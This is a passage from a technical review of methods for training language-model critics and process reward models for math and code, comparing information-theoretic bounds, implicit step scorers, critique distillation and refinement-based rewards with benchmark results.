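The last term can't be negative, and I(Z;D|Y,R) can't exceed H(D|Y,R), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known. Dropping the former and replacing the latter by its maximum gives I(Z;Y|R) ≥ I(Z;D|R) − H(D|Y,R). Combining this with the earlier inequality gives the bound:

I(Z;Y|R) ≥ H(D|R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D|Y,R)

The critic's thought must contain information about the steps if three conditions hold: the verdict is hard to guess in advance, the critic usually gets it right, and whether the steps are correct largely determines whether the answer is correct.

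Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and R carries no information about which is which, so H(D|R) is 1 bit. Suppose also that the critic's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, so H_b(0.1) is 0.469 bits, and that the step labels leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The thought must then provide at least 1 − 0.469 − 0.2 = 0.331 bits about the steps.

Now suppose a model can guess the verdict from R with about 89% accuracy before writing anything, so that H(D|R) is only 0.5. The bound becomes 0.5 − 0.469 − 0.2 = −0.169, which guarantees nothing because information is never negative.

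The residual of 0.2 bits may also be too low. Fan and colleagues expect it to be small in math, where a solution with sound steps nearly always has the right answer and one with a flawed step usually doesn't. As a rough check, 521 of the 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench still reach the right answer. Someone who knows only whether a solution contains an error is therefore left with about 0.51 bits of uncertainty about its outcome label. Knowing which step is wrong would reduce that, and such solutions may be rarer on the MATH problems used in training. But if the residual is 0.51, the guarantee in the favourable example falls from 0.331 bits to about 0.02.

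The argument also needs R to lose information, so that it captures roughly what the model can tell at a glance. With unlimited computation, the text of a math problem and its solution would be enough to work out whether the final answer is right. If R preserved all of that text, H(D|R) would therefore be 0 and the bound would be trivial. Fan and colleagues assume that R loses information in this way, which is plausible for hard problems, but they don't estimate how much uncertainty is left.

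Even under ideal conditions, the bound can't guarantee that a critic locates errors. D has two values, so H(D|R) is at most 1 bit, and so is the bound. An eight-step solution has nine possibilities for the first error: one of the eight steps, or none. If all nine are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂(9) ≈ 3.17 bits.

A thought that encodes only "the answer is wrong" can satisfy the bound. It implies that at least one step is probably flawed, but not which one. The theorem therefore permits a critic that always judges the whole solution correctly but, when the solution is flawed, picks one of the eight steps at random as the first error. This critic accepts every sound solution and finds the first error in 12.5% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 22.2. The theorem also applies only to the thought, while ProcessBench scores the step labels printed after it, and the reward doesn't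 require those labels to agree with the thought.

The theorem therefore doesn't imply that TIPS would reach 77.7 and 85.2 instead of something near 22, which is an empirical finding. TIPS probably scored this high because a language model can rarely tell that an answer to a competition problem is wrong without either solving the problem again or finding the mistake, and the prompt steers it towards finding the mistake.

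### Scorers that learn from outcomes without writing

If critics need to write out their reasoning to learn step-checking from outcome labels, models that learn from those labels without writing any reasoning should be bad at locating errors. Several groups have built such models, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) classes as "implicit" process reward models because they infer step scores from weaker evidence than step labels.

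A crude way to do this is to give every step the outcome label of its solution, as *FreePRM* (2025) does. If the first error is in step 7 of 8, the six correct steps before it also get the label "wrong". The method lets the model assign part of its probability to a third option, besides right and wrong, to absorb some of this noise.

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, instead look for the point where a solution starts to go wrong. They train a model to predict the outcome label after every step, so that its score approximates the probability of reaching a correct final answer from there. They treat a sharp relative drop in the score as an error. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is a drop of 62.5%, which exceeds their 50% threshold, so they label that step and all later ones wrong. They then train the model further on these labels. In an early test on arithmetic slips, where the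 two sides of an equals sign don't match, drops in the score identified errors with an F1 of 0.88. That test favours the method, because arithmetic slips are abrupt and usually ruin the answer. In other cases, the score can fall after a correct step that leads in an unpromising direction, and it may not fall after a harmless error.

ImplicitPRM, from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, gets step scores from the probabilities that language models assign to text. It defines the score of a solution y as

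r(y) = β log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_θ(y) is the probability of the solution under the model in training, π_ref(y) is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. Training on outcome labels makes this score high for solutions with right answers and low for those with wrong ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and each step has its own share of the total. With β = 0.05, a step that is twice as probable under the trained model as under the reference model contributes about +0.035.

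Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after any step equals a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the reference model might continue. This identity follows from the way probabilities multiply, so it holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It makes the step scores consistent with the model's own score for the whole solution, but it doesn't ensure that they drop at a false step.

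Their tests didn't measure that either. They used Best-of-N on MATH problems, which only requires ranking whole solutions, and training on outcome labels directly develops that skill. ImplicitPRM did better on these tests than their version of Math-Shepherd with a small fraction of the compute, and adding Monte Carlo step labels didn't improve it further.

Fan and colleagues retrained AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested them on error location. With the 3,200 solutions that TIPS used, AutoPSV scored 28.6 on ProcessBench and ImplicitPRM 26.7. With 197,000 solutions they reached 45.3 and 41.5, still well below TIPS at 77.7 and also below the 63.8 that Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored when simply prompted to write a critique. More than half of the 32-point gap between TIPS and the better AutoPSV run therefore existed before TIPS training began. That part reflects the advantage of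 reasoning in writing over giving a score at once, and only the rest comes from the reward.

### Blaming the weakest step

AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM might do badly because of how they divide blame among the steps, rather than because they don't write anything out. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They base their own scorer on the assumption that a solution is only as good as its worst step. After each step, the scorer estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. It combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution and learns by comparing that prediction with the outcome label.

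Combining the step estimates by taking their maximum failed because the scorer learned to output almost zero after every step except the last, when it could see the whole solution and simply judge the outcome. Jia and colleagues therefore use a weighted average in which an estimate p gets a weight proportional to e^(p/α), so every step has some influence and the most suspicious step has the most. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37. The weighted average is 0.87 with α = 0.2, close to the maximum, and 0.52 with α = 1.

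They prove that, with a small enough α, the true labels are the only scores that minimise the expected loss. This is a stronger result about locating errors than the TIPS bound, and it needs stronger assumptions. The whole-solution label must be "wrong" exactly when some step is wrong, which false-positive solutions violate. Error-free beginnings must also appear often enough in error-free solutions, since otherwise the data would not show that those beginnings are error-free. The theorem describes the best possible scorer, which training may not find.

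| Starting model | Training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Answer-checked, 445,000 solutions | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Answer-checked, 445,000 solutions | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | One label per solution, derived from human step labels, 30,000 solutions | 64.3 |

With answer-checked labels, the scorer beat ImplicitPRM by 6.7 points with the Llama model and 7.7 with the Qwen model in Jia and colleagues' comparisons, but stayed far below TIPS. The 64.3 result is more of a challenge to Fan and colleagues, because it comes from a 4B model that generates no text and is about 16 points above their label-only critic after training. Jia and colleagues say it nearly matches the result for the same model trained on all the step labels. One label per solution can evidently teach a scorer a good deal about where errors are.

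Jia and colleagues, however, based these labels on human annotations rather than answer checks. They took solutions from PRM800K and labelled a solution "wrong" if the annotators had found any error in it. This rule marks false-positive solutions as wrong, whereas an answer check would pass them. To test how much that matters, they replaced up to 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones labelled "right", and F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Such mislabelling therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 40.2 and 64.3, although real false positives may mislead a scorer more systematically than these substitutes did. The starting model, the solutions and α also changed between the two experiments, and any of them could account for the rest of the gap.

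The result weakens the claim that written reasoning is essential, since a scorer can learn to locate errors without it. But in the two papers' own experiments, no scorer trained on answer-checked labels exceeded 45.3 without written reasoning, even with at least sixty times as much data as TIPS used to reach 77.7. Neither paper trains the weakest-link scorer on the 3,200 solutions used for TIPS, starting from the same model, so it is unclear how much of that difference is due to the writing.

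## The case for learning critiques from stronger models

Even before TIPS training, the two Qwen3-4B models could criticise solutions about as well as GPT-4o could in 2024. A weaker model may seldom finish a usable critique, leaving reinforcement learning almost nothing to reinforce. If only 1 critique in 100 reaches a verdict and the rest get no reward, about 92% of groups of eight critiques contain no verdict, and the critic learns nothing from them. Supporters of critique distillation therefore train the model to imitate good critiques before reinforcement learning.

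Two papers documented the problem in models that reason at length before answering. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen models to criticise their own solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The 7B model wrote an informative critique in 0% of cases and the 32B model in 8.5%, even though a critique only had to attempt a judgement of the earlier answer to count as informative. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often solved the problem afresh instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Changing a few words of the prompt could change F1 by 3 to 4 points.

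### The answer check as a filter

In critique distillation, a weaker student model learns from critiques written by a stronger teacher model. Teachers make mistakes, so developers usually sample several critiques of each solution and keep those whose verdict agrees with the outcome label. Distillation therefore selects its training critiques with the same answer check that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning.

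Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-CoT*, give an early example, with GPT-4-Turbo as the teacher. They used two rules:

- If the solution's final answer is wrong, the critique must flag a step, and a refinement that restarts from that step must reach the right answer.
- If the final answer is right, the critique must accept every step.

When a critique failed, they sampled another, up to 16 times. The refinement rule makes this filter stricter than checking the verdict alone, but some bad critiques still get through. A critique that flags a correct step before the real error can pass, because the refinement rewrites everything from the flagged step onwards, including the error.

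Zheng, Lou and colleagues checked 100 of the surviving critiques of each kind by hand. Of the critiques of wrong solutions to MATH problems, 85 named the first error and explained it correctly. Of the critiques of solutions with right answers, 92 were valid, and the other eight accepted a solution that contained an error.

Those eight are a small share, but the second rule produces them systematically. Suppose a teacher detects the flaw in a false-positive solution 90% of the time. The filter rejects every critique that reports the flaw, but if the 16 attempts are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one critique misses it and enters the training data. The student then learns to approve a flawed solution that the teacher usually rejects.

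Giving the teacher hints causes another problem. Zheng, Lou and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo a reference solution when it critiqued wrong solutions to MATH problems, then had it delete phrases such as "According to the reference" from its critiques. The student must find errors without a reference solution, but if the teacher found the error by comparing the two solutions, its critique may state the error without the reasoning needed to find it.

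### Copying critiques to get a better critic

Stricter filters use step labels. Khalifa and colleagues used such a filter when training their critic, ThinkPRM, as did Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *GenPRM*. Both critics are generative process reward models.

| Critic | Teacher | Training examples | Condition for keeping a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-CoT | GPT-4-Turbo, then partly the student itself | 188,455 for MATH | Verdict matches the outcome label; for wrong answers, a refinement also succeeds |
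| ThinkPRM | QwQ-32B-Preview | 1,000 | Every step judgement matches a human step label; the critique is not too long |
| GenPRM | QwQ-32B | 23,000 | Monte Carlo step labels and a model judge's labels agree on the whole solution |

The Critic-CoT student was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. After training, its verdicts matched the outcome label for 72.2% of solutions to MATH500 problems. A version trained to output step labels without explanations matched 63.8%, so the explanations were useful. Discarding the solutions that the critic rejected raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 512 solutions from 65.4% to 68.4%. Using the critiques to refine solutions repeatedly helped much less, raising accuracy from 57.6% to 57.8%.

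ThinkPRM needed far less data, with only 1,000 critiques containing about 8,000 step judgements. The filter kept a critique only if every judgement matched the human labels in PRM800K. Random guessing would pass a filter that checks one two-way verdict half the time, but would pass one that checks eight right-or-wrong judgements only once in 256 attempts. In Khalifa and colleagues' comparison, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than scorers trained on all of PRM800K, which has about 712,000 step labels.

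A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics, and much of the improvement came from learning to finish critiques. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 1.5B student gained more than 70 F1 points, so it must have started below 30. Before training, the 14B model's inaccurate critiques were concentrated at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, where it was often looping or overthinking. After training, most of its critiques were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, and far fewer lacked a usable verdict.

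QwQ-32B-Preview, which Khalifa and colleagues also trained on the critiques it had written as the teacher, is an exception. Its share of unusable outputs rose slightly, but its F1 still improved substantially. Better formatting can't explain that gain, so training the model on its own critiques, selected for accuracy, apparently improved its judgement as well.

In GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues replaced the human labels with automatic Monte Carlo labels for the steps in solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems. They accepted a step if the success rate of completions after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. The usual method accepts a step if any completion from it reaches the right answer, so it would accept a step that lowers the success rate from 50% to 10%, which GenPRM labels wrong.

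For each step, QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis and a Python script to test it, received the script's output and gave a judgement. Zhao and colleagues discarded an entire solution if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge disagreed about any step, which removed about 51% of the candidates. As with ThinkPRM, the filter compares labels and doesn't check whether the explanation is sound.

The 7B student scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, while a model trained on the same data to output labels without written reasoning scored 60.0. Averaging eight critiques of each solution raised GenPRM's score to 80.5. A version trained without the scripts scored 78.8 with the same averaging, so code contributed little. The student's 15-point advantage over the label-only model includes the benefit of reasoning in writing at test time. The main comparison doesn't include the starting model prompted as a critic,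 so it doesn't show how much the student gained from copying the stronger model's critiques.

### Copying critiques to get a better solver

Other groups train on critiques to make a model better at solving problems, which it then does without writing a critique. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, started from questions and answers collected from educational websites. GPT-4o wrote critiques of 50,000 answers, and the student learned to reproduce them. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six math benchmarks after training on different texts:

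| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Website answers, more than half of them wrong | 35.1 |
| Website answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini's critiques of website answers | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of website answers | 57.1 |

The fairest baseline is training on GPT-4o's answers, because GPT-4o also wrote the critiques. Training on critiques scored 6.7 points higher, and still 4.8 points higher when Wang and colleagues used only short ones. Even critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini slightly outperformed GPT-4o's answers. Wang and colleagues did not filter the critiques by checking answers, and about 20% of the 50 they inspected by hand contained inaccuracies, so a solver can evidently benefit from fairly noisy critiques.

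The method also takes little training compute. The trained model averaged 50.2 on five benchmarks, compared with 50.9 for SimpleRL, a solver trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model. Training took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 1,152 for SimpleRL, though the 8 hours don't include generating GPT-4o's critiques.

Critique Fine-Tuning improved the model's problem-solving but did not make it a reliable critic. When Wang and colleagues had the model criticise and revise its own answers, it did worse than when it answered directly. It overlooked errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong.

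Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, report that a model that has learned to write critiques becomes worse at giving other kinds of output, a drawback they call format drift. After Critique Fine-Tuning on GPT-4o's critiques, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 76.9% to 55.6% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Wang and colleagues' model had risen from 26.6% to 33.5% on the same test, but it started with no instruction training, so it had much less instruction-following ability to lose.

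Critique-Guided Distillation avoids the problem by making the critique an input. The student receives a problem, its own earlier answer and the teacher's critique, and learns to write the teacher's refined answer. In symbols, training minimises

−log S(ŷ | x, y′, c)

where S is the probability under the student, x the problem, y′ the student's answer, c the critique and ŷ the refined answer. At test time the student gets only x. It never learns to write critiques, so the method can improve a solver but can't supply a critic.

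Trained with 100,000 examples and a 70B Llama teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 46.9 on five math benchmarks, and its IFEval score stayed at 76.1%. Its math average was 41.5 after Critique Fine-Tuning with the same teacher and 43.7 after copying the teacher's ordinary answers. Much of the math advantage comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Without it, the lead over Critique Fine-Tuning shrinks from 5.4 points to about 3, and the lead over copying ordinary answers shrinks from 3.2 to about 1.6.

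Critique-Guided Distillation also did better than Critique Fine-Tuning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With S1.1-32B as the teacher, the model averaged 49.0 after Critique-Guided Distillation. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report an average of 46.9 for Critique Fine-Tuning, but the five scores in that row average 42.2, so the lead is larger than their table suggests.

They also tested whether the student uses the content of the critiques. On about 10,000 problems, they kept the student's answers and the refined answers fixed and changed only the critiques. The student scored 31.7% on AMC23 with relevant critiques, 26.7% with one generic sentence in place of every critique, and 18.3% with critiques of unrelated problems. The order was the same on MATH-500, but the scores were much closer, at 55.5%, 54.0% and 53.3%. So the content of the critiques matters, though perhaps not by much on ordinary problems.

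### Solving and criticising in one model

Double-Checker trains a reasoning model to criticise and revise its own answers at test time. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained it on only 1,730 examples, some of them ordinary solutions and others critiques with refinements, written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. They told the teacher model whether each answer was right before it wrote the critique, and kept a refinement only if it reached the right answer. The trained model solves a problem, criticises its solution and tries again until it judges its answer correct or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

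The 7B model's average on five benchmarks rose from 51.1% to 61.9%, compared with 53.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems. On AIME 2024, the trained model scored 57.3% before any self-critique, 62.7% after one round and about 66.5% after three. The three rounds raised token use from 13,500 to 24,900. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain, because when Xu, Chen and colleagues prompted an untrained version to reconsider its answers, it improved only from 56.7% to 58.7%.

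Training raised the accuracy of the 32B model's first answers on AIME 2024 from 72.1% to 77.7%, and one round of self-critique added another 2.1 points. Because most of the gain came before it wrote any critique, the larger model seems to have improved mainly as a solver, much as in Critique Fine-Tuning.

Part of the 7B model's average gain is suspect as well. Its score on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice science test, rose from 20.7% to 44.4%. Guessing would give 25%, so the untrained model probably didn't present its answers properly. Without GPQA, the average gain falls from 10.8 points to 7.6.

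### Whether students copy more than the form

Sceptics object that imitation may teach a student model what a critique looks like without teaching it to check the solution. The training method gives some reason to expect this, because it weights every token equally. The sentence that identifies the error therefore counts no more than a routine phrase of the same length, and routine phrases are easier to learn because they recur in every example.

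One example is a critique by the 14B version of ThinkPRM. The solution it checks correctly finds that cutting a unit cube from one corner of a 4 by 2 by 2 block leaves the surface area at 40. After approving all four steps, the critic notes that cuts can sometimes change the surface area, then dismisses the doubt with "in this case, it seems to hold up". This reads like a second check but contains no calculation. The developers of RefCritic, another critic whose training starts with distillation, similarly found that imitation made verdicts more accurate but hardly helped a solver repair its solutions.

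The evidence doesn't support the strongest version of this objection. QwQ-32B-Preview improved without producing fewer unusable outputs, and students in Critique-Guided Distillation did worse when the critiques were irrelevant. Still, some of the largest gains, such as the 70 points for the smallest ThinkPRM model, came from models that had trouble producing a usable answer.

Supporters can accept much of the objection, because they often treat imitation as preparation for reinforcement learning. A student model that has learned to go through the steps and end with a verdict produces critiques that a reward function can compare. Stepwise Think-Critique trained its model in this order, and the model caught far more wrong steps after reinforcement learning than after copying GPT-5's critiques. AgentV-RL and DeepCritic also begin with a supervised stage.

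But every version of Stepwise Think-Critique had the supervised start, so its results don't show that copying critiques was necessary. RL Tango skipped the supervised start and scored far below GenPRM's 7B student on ProcessBench, but its critic started from a base model, while GenPRM's student started from a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. TIPS also used no copied critiques, and the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with it scored slightly above GenPRM's 7B student. The need for a supervised start therefore seems to depend on the starting model, and it is weaker for recent small models than for those of 2024.

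### The ceiling set by the teacher

A student that learns only by copying can't be expected to go far beyond its teacher. QwQ-32B, the teacher for GenPRM, scored 83.7 on ProcessBench. The best student, with the same number of parameters, scored 77.6, or 82.6 when Zhao and colleagues averaged eight of its critiques.

Filtering loosens this limit. Zheng, Lou and colleagues point out that their student learns from the best of the teacher's many attempts, so a single attempt by the student could be better than a single attempt by the teacher. ThinkPRM offers some support: the 14B student did better than its teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, even after the teacher had trained on the same filtered critiques. But the 14B model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so some of its ability may have come from that earlier training.

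Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. The Thinking version of Qwen3-4B reached 85.2 with TIPS, slightly above QwQ-32B. Not needing a teacher matters most to developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to copy. They can still filter their own model's critiques, as Khalifa and colleagues did with QwQ-32B-Preview, but filtering can't add a correct critique that the model never writes.

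## The case for rewarding critiques that lead to corrected solutions

A vague critique can get the same verdict-agreement reward as one that helps a solver correct its solution, so some researchers also reward the critic when its critiques lead to corrected solutions. The solver rewrites its solution using the critique, a step called refinement, and the answer check shows whether the new answer is right. Critic-CoT already used this test to filter training critiques, and the methods below use it as a reward.

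### Better verdicts, few repairs

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first tested what happens when solvers are trained to imitate critiques. The two solvers, each with 14 billion parameters, were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary model from 2024, and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A larger distilled model criticised their solutions and suggested improvements. The researchers kept about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts on the final answer, trained each 14B model to copy them, and tested the resulting critics on solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

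| Solver | Critic | Verdict accuracy (%) | Solver's accuracy after refinement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | – | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Same model, prompted | 51.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Same model after imitation | 80.6 | 15.0 |
| R1-distilled 14B | None | – | 49.2 |
| R1-distilled 14B | Same model, prompted | 71.5 | 52.1 |
| R1-distilled 14B | Same model after imitation | 78.9 | 51.4 |

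For the Qwen2.5 model, verdict accuracy rose by almost 29 points, but the solver's accuracy rose by only half a point. Tang and colleagues blame shallow critiques. The Qwen2.5 critic wrote fewer than 500 tokens on average. Critics often reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, or located an error and then gave vague advice.

The 80.6% is less impressive than it looks, though. This solver gets only 14.4% of the problems right, so unless Tang and colleagues balanced the test solutions, a critic that rejected every one of them would have scored about 86%. Much of the rise may simply come from rejecting more. The R1-distilled solver is right about half the time, so its rows are better evidence, and there too the verdicts improved without helping refinement. (The small drop from 52.1 to 51.4 isn't reliable. In the paper's main results, the same two critics score 50.0 and 51.3.)

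### A reward with two terms

RefCritic, published in July 2025, follows the imitation stage with reinforcement learning on a combined reward:

R = R_j + λ · R_r

R_j is the verdict-agreement reward. The solver writes eight refinements per critique. If the original solution was wrong and the critic rejected it, R_r is the share of those refinements that reach the right final answer. Otherwise, R_r is 0. The constant λ sets the weight of R_r.

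Suppose the critic correctly rejects a solution and three of the eight refinements succeed. Then R_j is 1 and R_r is 3/8, so with λ = 1 the critique's reward is 1.375. The reward is 1 for a correct approval or a correct rejection that leads to no successful refinements, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

When all eight critiques in a GRPO group correctly reject a solution, the critic can still learn from the second term because their repair rates can differ. But measured repair rates are noisy. If a critique leads to a repair 3/8 of the time, the share measured over eight refinements has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so one critique can easily get two successes while an equally good one gets four. Measuring the rates also takes a lot of computation, because eight critiques with eight refinements each require 64 more solutions to one problem. Tang and colleagues therefore trained for 600 steps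 with λ = 0, then for 300 steps with λ = 1.

As a side effect, this reward encourages the critic to reject doubtful solutions more often. Suppose a solution is wrong with probability q and, as before, 3/8 of refinements succeed. Rejecting it earns 1.375q on average and approving it earns 1 − q, so rejection earns more once q exceeds 0.42, compared with 0.5 under the verdict-agreement reward. The extra rejections don't lower the critic's average reward in training, but in use, a false rejection makes the solver rewrite a solution that was already right.

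### How much the refinement term adds

To isolate the refinement term, Tang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 critic in several ways. The scores are the solver's accuracy after one round of critique and refinement, in percent:

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then combined reward from the start | 19.5 | 21.4 | 54.3 |
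| Then verdict reward, then more verdict reward | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Then verdict reward, then combined reward | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

On AIME 2025, switching to the combined reward raised the score from 18.5 to 21.2. But the critic also trained for longer, and the same extra training on verdicts alone gave 19.6. With equal training, the gain is therefore 1.6 points on AIME 2025, 1.3 on AIME 2024, and 2.1 on OlympiadBench. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 1.6 points is about half a problem. Gains on all three tests are better evidence than a gain on any one of them, although Tang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

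Verdict-only training raised the AIME 2025 score from 15.0 to 19.6, about three-quarters of the total gain from reinforcement learning. A critic trained only on verdicts evidently learns to write critiques that a solver can use. The imitation experiment is therefore evidence against stopping at imitation, but much weaker evidence against the verdict-agreement reward.

The R1-distilled critic gained even less from the second stage. Its score rose from 55.1 to 56.3 on AIME 2025, but fell from 73.5 to 72.8 on AIME 2024 and from 80.4 to 80.3 on OlympiadBench. To keep costs down, Tang and colleagues ran the control for extra training only on the Qwen2.5 critic, so the 1.2-point rise may come from the extra training rather than from refinement. Perhaps a solver that reasons at length can find its own mistake once told there is one. If so, detailed advice will matter less for current models, most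 of which reason this way.

### Why repairs can't be the only reward

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a critic's reward needs the verdict term. They trained a Qwen2.5-3B critic on GSM8K with a fixed solver that had learned to follow critiques, and compared three rewards based only on the solver's answers before and after refinement.

| Answer before and after | Refined answer is right | Improvement | Correction bonus |
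|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All three rewards failed, each improving the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong solutions while worsening them on the other. The first two made the critic too conservative, so it protected right answers but led to few corrections of wrong ones. The correction bonus made the critic too aggressive, so the solver fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones.

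For example, suppose a third of the solutions are wrong and the critic can't tell which. If it criticises a solution, the solver repairs a wrong answer 30% of the time and keeps a right one 80% of the time. If it approves, nothing changes. Under the first reward, approving everything earns 0.67 on average and criticising everything earns 0.63. Under the correction bonus, approving everything earns 0.13 and criticising everything earns 0.21. The critic would earn more under either reward by learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but that is much harder than approving or criticising everything.

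Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. The first uses the verdict-agreement reward. The second adds a reward of 1 for a right answer after refinement, keeps the verdict reward at a reduced weight, and penalises the critic for drifting away from the first-stage model. (The weight is 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in the appendix, so it is unclear how much the verdict reward was reduced.) These are the results on MATH, in percent:

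| Critic | Verdict accuracy, 3B | After refinement, 3B | Verdict accuracy, 7B | After refinement, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9 | – | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.6 | 51.8 |
| Refinement reward only, with PPO | 65.1 | 44.5 | 68.0 | 52.3 |
| Refinement reward only, with GRPO | 69.3 | 46.1 | 71.4 | 53.9 |
| Critique-RL | 82.8 | 48.6 | 85.2 | 58.4 |

Rewarding refinement alone improved verdicts by less than 4 points over imitation, while Critique-RL improved them by 16 to 18. This is good evidence that the verdict reward is needed.

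There is weaker evidence that the refinement reward is needed. The 3B solver scored 45.9 after the first stage alone, 2.7 points lower than after both stages. RefCritic had the same 2.7-point gap on AIME 2025, but controlling for extra training cut it to 1.6. Xi and colleagues don't report a comparable control with a longer first stage. Verdict accuracy also rose from 78.7% to 82.8% in the second stage, so some of the gain probably came from better verdicts.

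One of their comparisons gives a rough idea of the noise in the scores. They replaced the second-stage refinement reward with the "improvement" reward from the table above. For any solution, the two rewards differ only by a constant, which cancels in training, so they should produce equally good critics. The scores were nearly equal on MATH (48.6 and 48.2) but 2.8 points apart on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Removing either training stage changed the AQuA score by at most 2.8 points.

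### A precursor in programming

Xi and colleagues took the GRPO version of the refinement-only reward from CTRL, a method for training code critics that Xie, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (February 2025). In CTRL, the critic reads a program and suggests changes, the solver revises the program, and the critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests. The critic and the solver both started from the 32B Qwen2.5-Coder model.

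The critic first learned by imitation. To produce the examples, Xie and colleagues ran each program and gave a model hints based on the results, such as the error message and the failing test. They then removed the hints and trained the critic to write the same critiques without them. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, these were the results in percent:

| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
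|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

Imitation led to more repairs, but the solver also broke more working programs, and the two effects cancelled out. Reinforcement learning then added 3.4 points, 1.2 from additional repairs and 2.2 from breaking fewer working programs. Much of what the critic learned from the refinement reward was therefore when to leave a solution alone. Its verdicts barely changed, with F1, averaged over passing and failing programs, rising from 68.6 to 69.1. That agrees with what Xi and colleagues later found in math.

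The critic also helped a stronger solver. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, the critic's feedback raised the share of problems solved from 20.6% to 23.0%, compared with 21.0% when GPT-4o critiqued its own programs.

### One model that criticises and corrects itself

The solver and the critic can also be one model. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (ACL 2025), Bao, Yu and colleagues train a model to solve a problem, criticise its solution and then correct it. They generate new solutions, critiques and corrections throughout training, because they found that a critic trained on an earlier version's mistakes was worse at judging the current version's.

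The solution, critique and correction each have their own reward. The solution gets 1 if its answer is right, and the correction gets 1 plus a bonus if it is right. The critique gets m/n + h, where m of the n corrections sampled after it are right, and h is −1 if the critique is "hallucinatory" and 0 otherwise. If three of eight corrections are right, the critique gets 0.375 without the penalty and −0.625 with it.

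Bao and colleagues penalize a critique as hallucinatory if it finds fault with a solution whose answer is right, or finds none in a solution whose answer is wrong. The answer check therefore decides most cases, and the penalty is close to a reward for matching its verdict. The penalty does not apply when a critique invents an error in a solution whose answer is wrong.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model averaged 78.4% accuracy on four math benchmarks, compared with 73.2% without the special reward for critiques. That 5.2-point difference is large, but it doesn't separate the effect of rewarding repairs from that of the penalty. The model's reported score on MATH problems after correction is also inconsistent. It is 78.6% in one table and 76.6% in another, while the competing methods' scores are the same in both. In the second table, the model's first attempts were right 71.3% of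 the time, compared with 73.9% for a model trained only by imitation, so its advantage came entirely from the corrections.

In May 2026, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, applied similar rewards to the model that receives criticism. It answers a science question, reads a challenge and answers again. The reward depends on both answers:

- Wrong, then right: +1
- Right, then right: +0.6
- Wrong, then wrong: −0.1
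- Right, then wrong: −1

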